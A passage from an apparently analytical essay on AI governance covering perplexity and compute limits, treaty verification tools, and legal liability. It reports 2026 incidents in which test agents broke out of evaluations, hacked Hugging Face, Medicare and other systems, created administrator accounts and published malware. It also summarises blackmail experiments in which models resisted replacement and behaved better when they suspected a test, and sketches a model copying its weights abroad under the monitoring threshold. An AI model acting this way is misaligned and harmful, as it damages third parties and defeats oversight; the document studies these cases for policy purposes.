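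One proposed fix is to regulate a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and running computation. The arithmetic is sensible, but the total an inspector has to check can keep changing. Training computation is fixed once the training run ends, whereas a customer can decide a year later to run the same model a hundred times longer on each question.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

In late 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed measuring the result of training instead of the effort. Their yardstick, perplexity, describes how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each new piece of it, assigns a probability to every possible continuation. If p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the pieces that actually came next, then

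loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the right continuation a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. At one quarter, the perplexity is 4. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued on 22 November for industry-wide limits on AI models, based on perplexity and other measurements. Laboratories would promise not to cross the limits until they understood their models better and had better tools for monitoring them, and they would check each other's safety claims. Pachocki published OpenAI's own perplexity scores, although he acknowledged that they show competitors where the company stands. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on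 AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that these scores, given as logarithms, fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models.

A week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, backed the idea in a post. They wanted limits that loosen as safety methods improve, with proof of adequate safeguards at each step. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post does not specify a first limit, who would check compliance, or any penalty.

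The advantage of a perplexity limit over a compute threshold is that better algorithms don't weaken it, because a developer that finds a more efficient way to train a better predictor reaches the limit sooner. Its main weakness is that it covers only pretraining, the first stage of training. Later reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers, can add a great deal of ability without improving its perplexity.

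Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this objection on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in return and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but thought it had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. As Lorica summarises it, Anthropic worries that a cap on pretraining would push laboratories to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and would leave them time to find better training methods.

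OpenAI's graph supports the objection. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in pretraining, though they were released almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly everything OpenAI released in that time. The blog adds that scores depend on a model's data and on its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into pieces, so two companies' numbers are hard to compare.

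Developers could also cheat by making a capable model score badly. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It gives every Z a probability of zero, and since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its loss on any text containing a Z is infinite, the worst possible score. An auditor would easily catch that trick, but detecting subtler ones would require experts to read the training code and data, and perhaps to retrain the model briefly to bring out hidden abilities.

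Larsen and colleagues also worry that discoveries will accumulate unused while the limit is in force. A thief could take them, or a company that broke the agreement could use them all at once and quickly return to its old course. Larsen and colleagues would still adopt the limit, ideally along with curbs on algorithm research, because it would buy time and a poor standard could be amended later. That seems right for a voluntary arrangement among a few companies that want it to work. The limit would be much harder to run between hostile governments, because measuring perplexity requires access to the model, while counting chips requires access only to the building.

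### What it takes to see a training run

At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, one chip would need 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 69 million hours, to perform 10²⁶ operations. A developer can spread those chip-hours over many chips or many months. The power figures below are based on an assumed 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the servers and cooling.

| Number of chips | Time to perform 10²⁶ operations | Power |
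|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 140 megawatts |
| 10,000 | 289 days | 14 megawatts |
| 1,000 | 7.9 years | 1.4 megawatts |
| 16 | 495 years | 22 kilowatts |

A site that draws 140 megawatts uses as much electricity as a small city. It needs its own substation and rows of cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. Ten thousand chips are easier to hide among ordinary industry, but the developer then has to keep them hidden for most of a year.

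Inspectors might nonetheless find the slower run more easily. If they visit each data centre once every 90 days, at times the operator can't predict, they will visit at least three times during the 289-day run. The 29-day run has about a two-thirds chance of starting and finishing between visits. Relying on visits alone would favour the developer with the most chips, so an agreement would also need records of what the chips did between visits.

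The trillion-weight model in the earlier examples needs only about 16 H100s to run, and the largest cluster above has 6,250 times as many. Together, the 16 chips draw about as much power as a street charger supplies to an electric car. Satellites will not find them, and an operator who sees them in constant use will assume that a customer is running a chatbot.

The hardware needed for a given level of ability also seems to be shrinking. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. Some of that decline comes from cheaper chips and some from smaller models, and both make it easier to run a stolen or escaped copy of a model. A regime could therefore detect every large training run and still miss such a copy.

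### The inspector's tools

A chip inventory is a register of who owns each advanced chip and where it is. Starting one now would be easier in one respect than it may ever be again, because most of the chips are still in the United States. But Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year, so a register that took several years to negotiate would begin with a large backlog of unrecorded chips.

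A register would also miss smuggled chips. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes trade data suggesting that $3 billion of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia. At the price given earlier for 16 H100s, that sum would buy about 96,000 of them, enough to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in a month. The smuggled chips probably went to many buyers and were not all H100s, but a register that missed so many chips could not rule out a secret run.

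Location checks could make it easier to verify where AI chips are. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional software to help customers see where their chips are, partly by measuring the delay in messages between the chip and Nvidia's servers. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip replies to a server in Frankfurt within 10 milliseconds, it must be within about 1,000 kilometres, since the signal travels both ways, and so can't be in Shanghai. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, because it may just have a bad connection. The check also can't locate a chip that its owner has disconnected.

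Data-centre inspections are the most familiar method. Inspectors can count racks, compare serial numbers with the register, and read the electricity meter. They can also check the cabling, because training a large model requires very fast links between chips and most other work does not. These checks need no new technology, but an inspector who finds 100,000 busy chips with fast links learns only that somebody could be training a large model, not that anyone is.

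To learn what the chips are doing, inspectors need records that the operator can't change without being detected. In a tamper-evident log, each entry contains a fingerprint of the entry before it. If someone changes an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next entry, and the mismatch continues through the rest of the log. The operator gives inspectors the latest fingerprint every day, so it can't secretly replace the whole log either. Engineers have used such logs successfully since 2013 to catch forged website certificates. The logs can prove that nobody changed a record after it was written, but they can't stop an operator from writing a false entry in the first place.

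Inspectors can test the entries by repeating some of the work. Suppose the developer saves the model's state at 1,000 points during training, and the inspectors pick 100 of the stretches between them at random and rerun those on their own computers. If the developer falsified 20 stretches, the inspectors have about an 88% chance of catching at least one. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud tested related checks in 2023 and caught every attack known from earlier research of this kind. The models they used were tiny compared with today's leading ones, and checking larger models takes far more computing. Repeating a tenth of a 10²⁶-operation training run takes 10²⁵ operations, so the inspectorate would need 10,000 trusted chips for a month to check one developer once.

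Some AI chips on sale since 2023, including the H100, can also use a secret key to sign a report on their own condition, a process called remote attestation. A customer can use it to confirm that a rented chip has its security features switched on. A treaty version would have to report more than current chips do. It would sign a record of how much the chip had calculated, and perhaps whether it was training or running a model, without revealing the model.

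They are also vulnerable to someone who can open the server's case. In October 2025, researchers built a device for under $1,000 that, when placed between a server's processor and its memory, extracted the signing keys of Intel and AMD processors. With those keys, they could make a computer's protections appear to be on when they were off, including protections for Nvidia's AI chips. The manufacturers had designed the system mainly to stop software attacks. A government that wanted to cheat would have a much larger budget and would keep the chips in its own building, so an agreement would also need tamper-proof enclosures, seals and visits.

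All of these tools exist in some form, but no agreement between states has yet applied them to AI. Nuclear history suggests that testing them jointly would help. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons, but for years Washington suspected violations, partly because seismologists could not measure explosions precisely enough. In 1988 each side let the other's scientists measure a test on its territory, and the treaty came into force in 1990. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and James McKeon (2026) propose an exchange of verification experts for AI and urge those experts to prepare the technical work even while an agreement looks unlikely. They think politics has been a bigger obstacle to nuclear verification than technology.

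### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the Soviet Union and the United States were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed visits to suspicious sites. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. They also disagreed about procedures and treaty language, and the talks failed. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that would have needed inspectors on the ground.

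Neither number came from a technical calculation, but invented figures can show how the number of visits affects the chance of detecting a secret test. Suppose 20 tremors a year remain unexplained and inspectors choose at random which ones to visit. If one is a secret test, three visits have a 15% chance of finding it and seven have a 35% chance. If five are secret tests, the chances of finding at least one rise to 60% and 92%. Inspectors would probably miss a single test under either offer, but with seven visits they would probably detect a series of tests. Whether the better odds justified four more visits depended on how much damage one secret test could do and what else the inspectors might learn.

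Governments have good reason to fear what inspectors might learn. In 1999 American officials acknowledged that spies had worked undercover on United Nations inspection teams in Iraq. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this kind of risk to explain why arms control is so rare. A state needs enough access to know that its rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses in the rival that the state could exploit in a war. If one side needs more access than the other can safely give, they won't reach a deal, even when both would prefer one.

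AI makes the overlap worse in some ways. A map of data centres is also a list of targets for sabotage, and the training code that would prove compliance is what a rival would most like to steal. The problem arose even between two American organisations that had chosen to work together. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions freely but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. That motive is reasonable, but readers have to take a good deal on trust.

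Daley argues that progress on one of these problems can worsen another. His test case is a modest agreement in which China and the United States declare every training run above a certain size and let a joint secretariat check. If American laboratories hand over summaries that hide their methods, analysts in Beijing can't be sure the summaries are complete, and Chinese opponents of the agreement demand fuller records. Better AI tools let the analysts learn more from what they already have, perhaps working out a model's design from the pattern of a data centre's power use. That improves their chance of detecting a violation, but it also gives the laboratories a reason to hand over less.

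The argument is persuasive about the direction of the pressure, but it doesn't show that the spiral is inevitable. Nuclear specialists have built devices called information barriers, which measure a secret object and show only a green or red light. Britain and Norway developed one together to check warheads without revealing their design. Attestation in AI chips is meant to work similarly, by confirming one fact and hiding the rest. If it can be made secure, it would provide more assurance without much more exposure. Each side would still have to trust the device, so they might argue instead about who designed it and who may take it apart.

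The agreement Daley examines also depends on both governments wanting it. He expects a state to welcome mutual warning if it thinks any lead will be small and temporary. A state that expects a large lead to bring lasting dominance has little reason to accept monitoring, however well it works.

### Proof of training and proof of aims

The methods described so far measure how much computation somebody used, where the chips are, or how well a model predicts text, but not what the finished system will try to do. Two models could have the same training computation, the same loss and equally accurate logs, yet only one might create spare administrator accounts at the bank.

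Inspectors could test for that behaviour directly, but the results would support only limited conclusions. As with the weapon trials discussed earlier, a model that completes 3,000 independent trials without a violation probably has a violation rate below 0.1% in similar conditions. If it performs a million tasks a day, it could still commit up to 1,000 violations daily. If it also recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves well whenever it does, only 300 of the trials are informative, and the limit rises to 1%, or 10,000 violations a day. Inspectors can't tell how many tests the model recognised, so they would not know which limit applies.

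Developers also read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, and some researchers try to interpret the calculations inside the model. Pachocki wants his limits to stay in place until better tools for this exist, which implies that the current ones are not good enough. Altman and Brockman think the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

Verification that covers only training is most useful to those who want a halt, because inspectors under MIRI's draft treaty would only have to confirm that no large training run took place. The tools above could come fairly close to confirming this for the next few years if governments allowed the necessary access.

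Proof of training is worth much less under a plan like OpenAI's, which lets developers pass each limit once they have shown adequate safeguards. The perplexity score can show that a laboratory has reached a limit, but it contributes almost nothing to judging the safeguards. That judgement depends on evidence that nobody yet knows how to produce reliably. A warning agreement of the sort Daley describes is an intermediate case. If the United States declares a large training run, China learns that a stronger American model may be coming and can ask about precautions, but it still can't tell whether American engineers will be able to control the model.

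If a model escaped, good training records would somewhat help the people searching for it. Searchers would know roughly how capable the model was and how much hardware each copy needed. They could also scan servers for files that matched the model's fingerprint, but a copy that had changed even one of its own weights would no longer match.

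## Whether rules made for people reach acts that no person ordered

Training records can show how a model was made, but a criminal court needs a person who did something wrong. Lawyers long had to use hypothetical cases to study what happens when an AI agent breaks into a computer without orders. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed real cases in enough detail to see which existing rules apply.

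### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. Each agent worked in an isolated environment, where it had to break into a practice program and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

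Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They found a way onto the internet, left each other messages on a shared internal service, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most of them already had their flags. They believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags, and they hoped to learn from Hugging Face's systems how to fool it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing. OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

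OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June security staff traced suspicious activity to the same kind of test and advised that it did not need to stop. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, unaware of its part in the intrusion, asked the company, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI did not connect its tests to the intrusion until 20 July, when it was investigating an attack on its own network. It told Hugging Face that day and the public the next day.

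iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said the FBI already knew of the intrusion by then. On 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a cyber-intelligence agency, published a notice about the risks of such agents. California's incident law probably did not require a report, since nobody was hurt and the models were in a test.

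### The Medicare portal

A month earlier, another OpenAI agent had broken into a government system during a task unrelated to hacking. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from documents that a minister gave to the Australian parliament. On 19 June, while researching medical spending, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or other personal information.

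OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing old runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found it the following afternoon. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

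OpenAI apologised for the Medicare hack and promised an Australian task force, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). It had already been criticised over a German wiki that a swarm of its agents hijacked earlier in the year. Nolan (2026) writes that OpenAI confirmed that incident only after Reuters reported it. OpenAI then promised a framework for reporting attacks by "escaped AI agents", according to MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026).

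Australia responded mainly with plans for new laws. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes a recommendation that the government consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", and mentions options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government also plans a dedicated AI regulator and significant penalties.

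### Anthropic's four cases

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic published three cases of its own on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and later added a fourth. In each, a Claude model had to retrieve a flag from a fictional target. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

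- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped when it recognised that they were real.
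- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026, after trying and failing to abort its task.

Anthropic found the first three by searching about 141,000 test transcripts, and did not identify the January case until August. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The company notified everyone affected and gave METR access for an independent investigation. The White House accord, which included a promise to prevent unintended hacking, followed in late September.

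Britain's AI Security Institute reported a separate case on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a security test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. Because the institute is part of the British government, the law of state responsibility could apply without any argument about whether a company's conduct counts as the state's.

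### Bad containment or bad conduct

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, reject the popular description of OpenAI's models as having "gone rogue" because they think it shifts responsibility away from the people who disabled the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. They write that the models followed OpenAI's instructions to find complex paths through a computer system, and that nobody had reliably enforced any boundaries. They conclude that much of the near-term risk is a problem of containment, which any organisation can work on without owning an advanced model.

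Anthropic at first took a similar view of its own cases, describing them in July as closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It changed its view in September, after researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with stronger evidence that the outside systems were real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm but kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, and called the conduct misaligned and reckless.

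These accounts are compatible because the open connection explains how Mythos 5 could reach a public software repository, while the model's disposition explains why it then put malware there. Either a closed connection or a more careful model would have prevented the harm. Anthropic accepts both explanations, and TechSpot quotes it as admitting that there was a "failure of operational security" and that its models are not "perfectly aligned".

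Woodward and Rogoyski are right about the test environment but go too far in saying that such a system has no representation of what its operator intends. One of the agents attacking Hugging Face wrote in its reasoning, "This is arguably unauthorized", and carried on. Others read the same messages and refused to take part. A model's written reasoning is imperfect evidence of why it acts as it does, but these agents could at least state the limit they were breaking. The containment account also fits the Medicare breach less well, since no one had asked that agent to attack anything.

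It would be just as wrong to read the incidents as a bid for power. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempt to evade oversight. The OpenAI case comes closer, because some agents stopped working on their own tasks and gathered credentials and access for the group. Staff later removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. This is power-seeking in the sense used here, much like the behavior of the bank's payments agent, but it served a narrow goal, which METR identified as fooling the scorer. Some agents also risked wrecking their own runs to gather information for the others, which would be unusual for a system trying to preserve itself.

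Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply when many of the runs ended on 12 July. A week later, agents based on a different unreleased model found access keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain control of an internal service. The keys had outlasted the agents that collected them, so later agents could gain power even though no single agent pursued it for long. One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

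### Who is guilty when nobody meant it

Computer-crime laws mostly depend on intent. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes someone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization". Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act, a person commits the offence of unauthorised access only if they intend to gain access and know it is unauthorised. Members of the Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cybercrime, agree to punish intentional unauthorised access.

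In the Medicare breach, the people who set the research task presumably did not intend any intrusion, and no court can convict the AI agent because it is not a person. Criminal law has a doctrine for crimes committed through someone or something that cannot be guilty. If a poisoner hands a nurse a fatal drink for a patient and tells her it is medicine, the poisoner is the murderer and the nurse is an innocent agent. The doctrine works well for misuse, where a thief directs an AI system, but it requires that someone involved had a guilty mind.

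The nearest precedent is from 1988, when Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself across the early internet. He said he wanted to expose security flaws, not do damage, but a mistake made the program spread much too fast and disable thousands of machines. In 1991 an American appeals court upheld his conviction, ruling that prosecutors had to prove he meant to access the computers, but not that he meant to harm them. The precedent covers unintended damage but not unintended access, because Morris built his program to enter machines he had no right to use. OpenAI, by contrast, meant its agents to attack practice targets it was entitled to attack.

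Some American and British offences cover people who recklessly cause damage, but a prosecutor must still show that somebody intended or knew about the unauthorised access or act. The warnings at OpenAI in May and June were about agents breaking rules on the company's own network. They would make it hard for OpenAI to say that it had no reason to worry, but they don't prove that anyone knew the agents were about to enter another company's servers.

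Convicting the company instead of an individual raises the same problem. American courts can hold a corporation guilty of an employee's crime, and have sometimes added together what different employees knew. They have been much more reluctant to combine employees' states of mind into an intention that no single employee had. Australian federal law lets a court attribute intent to a company whose culture encouraged or tolerated breaking the law. But it also requires an employee, agent or officer to have carried out the physical part of the offence, and "agent" almost certainly means a person acting for the company, not software.

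A failure-to-prevent offence is designed for cases where no one in charge intended the crime. Britain and Australia already use this model for bribery. A company is guilty if someone working for it pays certain bribes, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent them. But the bribery offence still depends on a person paying a bribe, and an AI agent cannot commit the underlying crime of hacking. Lawmakers would have to define the triggering event by what the system did, as California's safety law already does.

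A trial under such a law would be mostly about precautions, and the evidence might resemble OpenAI's own findings. The company already monitored agents' reasoning in many of its training runs, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT could also reduce the propensity to compromise infrastructure in these tests more than a hundredfold. A prosecutor could ask why OpenAI did not use such tools when it had them.

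### Negligence and strict liability

Civil courts don't need anyone to have intended the intrusion. A victim who sues for negligence has to show that the company owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions, and thereby caused damage. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the test for reasonable precautions as a formula: a defendant is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Where a precaution only reduces the risk, P is the amount by which the probability falls.

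Suppose, using invented numbers, that monitoring every security test costs $3 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a serious break-in to an outside company from 10% to 2%. If such a break-in does $50 million of damage, monitoring prevents an average of $4 million in damage a year, which is more than it costs, so a company that skips it is negligent. If the damage is $20 million, monitoring prevents an average of $1.6 million a year, which is less than it costs, so skipping it is not negligent. The victim then has to bear the loss, even though nobody disputes whose agent caused it.

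Courts are also reluctant to compensate purely financial losses in negligence. If an agent copies statistics and damages nothing, its victim has little to claim beyond the cost of investigators. The American computer-crime law lets victims sue, but only over a violation of that law, which again raises the question of intent. Data-protection laws may not help either, since their duties to report a breach generally fall on whoever held the data, which in the Medicare case was the victim.

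Strict liability would remove the argument about whether precautions were adequate. Someone who keeps a tiger is generally liable for the harm it does if it escapes, however strong the cage was. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), English judges held a mill owner liable under a similar rule after water from his new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine, although he had not been careless himself. An AI model that escapes from a test is more like the tiger than like an employee. But courts have narrowed the English rule considerably, and Australia's highest court made it part of ordinary negligence law in 1994, so a legislature would probably have to create strict liability for AI expressly.

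Even then, a company can't pay more in damages than its assets and insurance cover. If an escape has a one in a thousand chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected loss is $1 billion, but a company worth $50 billion can lose at most $50 billion. Its expected cost is therefore $50 million, a twentieth of the expected loss, so it will spend too little on prevention. Liability works reasonably well for a break-in at Hugging Face but becomes less adequate as the possible harm grows.

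### A model that copies itself abroad

Suppose an American company tests a new model in a data centre in Norway. Nobody tells the model to leave, but it copies its weights to 16 H100 chips it has rented from a cloud company in Japan under an invented name. For the first month it harms no one and pays the rent by writing software for clients who think they have hired a person.

None of the proposed limits on training would apply, because the copy is running, not being trained. MIRI's draft treaty would require monitoring only for clusters larger than 16 H100s, and this one is just small enough to be exempt. Export law applies when somebody decides to send the weights, and nobody did. Military lawyers would have no weapon to review. A rival government could sabotage the servers if it feared the model, but it would be attacking Japan, which had no part in building the system.

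Norway, Japan and the United States might each owe other countries due diligence, and Japan's duty would become much more concrete once somebody warned it. A claim for compensation would take years, and for the first month there would be no damage to claim for.

The police can do more than the law on intent suggests, because at first they would not know that no human was responsible. A false customer and a stolen file look like an ordinary crime, and investigators can seek a warrant against persons unknown. Someone had alerted the FBI to the Hugging Face intrusion before OpenAI knew that its own agents were the intruders. All three countries belong to the Budapest Convention, whose members keep contact points open around the clock and can ask each other to preserve computer data quickly. Preserving data protects evidence but does not shut down any system, and a formal request for evidence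 can take months.

| Instrument | Who is bound | What triggers action | How fast it comes | What could stop the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection treaty, if adopted | States and developers | Large training runs or large unmonitored clusters | Days to months | Inspectors, if the cluster were over the limit |
| Export licences | Whoever sends the item | A decision to export | A day for a letter, years for a penalty | Nothing directly |
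| Threat of sabotage | Nobody | A rival sees a dangerous project | Hours to weeks | An attack on servers in Japan |
| Weapons review | Armed forces | A new weapon | Before use | Nothing |
| State responsibility | States | Breach of a duty owed to another state | Years for a claim | The Japanese government, once warned |
| Computer-crime law | People and companies | A suspected intrusion or fraud | Hours to preserve data, months for evidence | Police seizure of the servers |
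| Accident-reporting law | Large developers | An incident that meets the legal definition | One to 15 days | Nothing directly |
| Civil liability | The developer | Provable damage | Years, or days for an urgent court order | A court order to the cloud company |
| Cloud contract | The customer and the cloud company | A breach of the terms of service | Minutes | Closing the account |

The last remedy is the fastest, and it isn't specific to weapons or AI. A cloud company can close an account because the customer gave a false name, without deciding whether the customer is a human thief or an AI system. Hugging Face similarly cut off its intruders on 13 July, a week before it learned who they were.

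But somebody has to tell the Japanese company. If the American state laws require a developer to report at all, the report goes to a government office in the United States, and even a 24-hour deadline might be too slow for a model that can copy itself within hours. Regardless of anybody's intent, developers should have to warn cloud companies directly as soon as they believe weights have left their control, and cloud companies should be legally protected if they suspend an innocent customer by mistake.

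Neither rule would help if the cloud company ignored the warning, or if a real person had agreed to rent the servers for the model. In the second case, though, there would at least be a person the law could apply to.

### Building the law into the system

Another approach is to make the AI system itself obey the law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) summarises and criticises a proposal for this by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues. They want developers to design AI agents that refuse to break the law even when breaking it would help the people they work for. They warn that the alternative is a market for "AI henchmen" that do whatever their owners want. In high-risk uses, especially in government, an agent would need a certificate of compliance before being deployed.

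O'Keefe and colleagues would make such an agent a "legal actor", which has duties but no rights. They also argue that law is a better standard than human values, because elected legislatures make it and people can look it up. Hernandez Delgado thinks the legal side is workable but sees no good reason to believe engineers can make a model law-abiding more reliably than they can give it good values. A model that follows only the letter of the law may find loopholes. To follow its spirit, the model has to understand what the law is for, which raises the question of values again.

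She supports her doubts with experiments that Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025 as "agentic misalignment". They gave 16 models from several developers a harmless business goal and control of an email account at a fictional company. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon and was having an affair. Nobody told the model to resist or suggested blackmail. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

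The blackmail disappeared when the model faced neither replacement nor a conflict between its goal and the company's plans. Explicit instructions not to do such things reduced it sharply but did not end it. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was in a test. An inspector certifying an agent would mostly see a rate close to 6.5%.

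These figures do not estimate how often office software will blackmail people, because the researchers deliberately closed off the better options and placed the affair where the model would find it. Later work supports the basic finding but shows that much depends on the circumstances. In 2025, Francesca Gomez reran the blackmail scenario on ten models in 66,600 trials and found an average blackmail rate of about 39% without any countermeasures. When the agent could report its concern to an outside reviewer who was sure to pause the decision, the rate fell to about 1%. She took the idea from how companies manage the risk of disloyal employees, so at least one rule made for people seems to work on models too, though apparently for different reasons.

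Newer Claude models showed far less of this misconduct in the original scenarios. Anthropic found almost none in Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, but the model's output often included remarks that it seemed to be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to that suspicion, some of the misconduct returned.

The incidents of 2026 are better evidence on law-following design because nobody staged them. To obey the law, an agent has to know the rule, judge the facts correctly and act on its judgement. Opus 4.7 misjudged the facts by assuming that the company was a permitted target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often. Training in the law would probably help such an agent. Mythos 5 misread the facts in a way that suited its task. A rule against hacking real companies would have had little effect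 while it kept concluding that the companies weren't real. Some of the Hugging Face agents got both the rule and the facts roughly right but still attacked after other agents urged them to.

Law-following design therefore looks useful as one layer of protection alongside others. In Anthropic's reconstruction of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. That improvement is worth having, but a regulator would be unlikely to license an agent that still broke into a stranger's computer that often.

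### Making the system a legal person

A related proposal would let people sue the AI system. Companies can own property and be defendants without having minds, so legal personhood does not require consciousness. Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, proposes that an advanced AI system operate through a company with a fixed purpose, inside a holding company that people control. The operating company would own assets that victims could claim, and the holding company would bear ultimate liability. The arrangement could be undone.

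Existing law offers partial models for legal action against an AI system itself. Hernandez Delgado points to Spanish investment funds, which are not legal persons but have their own tax numbers and assets and need an authority's approval to operate. An AI system with a similar status could have a reserve of money or computing time from which a court could pay the system's victims, and a regulator could withdraw its licence to compute. English courts also let a claimant sue a ship and have it arrested in port, whoever owns it.

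This would help with what lawyers call an orphan AI, whose owner has gone bankrupt or disappeared. It would do less to change the system's behaviour. A fine deters a company because its managers and shareholders want to keep the money. An AI system might have no use for money, or might treat the fine as a cost of reaching its goal. Hernandez Delgado describes a draft idea from the legal scholar Gabriel Weil, in which human intermediaries would promise the system rewards it wants in return for good conduct. The intermediaries would have to know what the system wants, and the system would have to trust promises that no court would enforce on its behalf.

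Personhood could also make loss of control worse. In the example above, the copied model needed a fictitious customer to rent its servers, and that lie allowed the cloud company to close the account. If the model could act through a lawful company, it could rent servers, hire people and go to court to keep its contracts, all in the company's name. In 2017, the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki similarly warned that companies run by algorithms would help people evade responsibility and commit crimes. Brensing's answer is to keep people in charge of the holding company. This is a sensible safeguard for a system that stays inside the structure, but it does not cover a copy that has escaped.

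A fund can compensate victims without the AI system being a legal person. A government could require the developer to carry insurance, as nuclear plant operators do, to pay victims.

### Detecting escaped systems from public evidence

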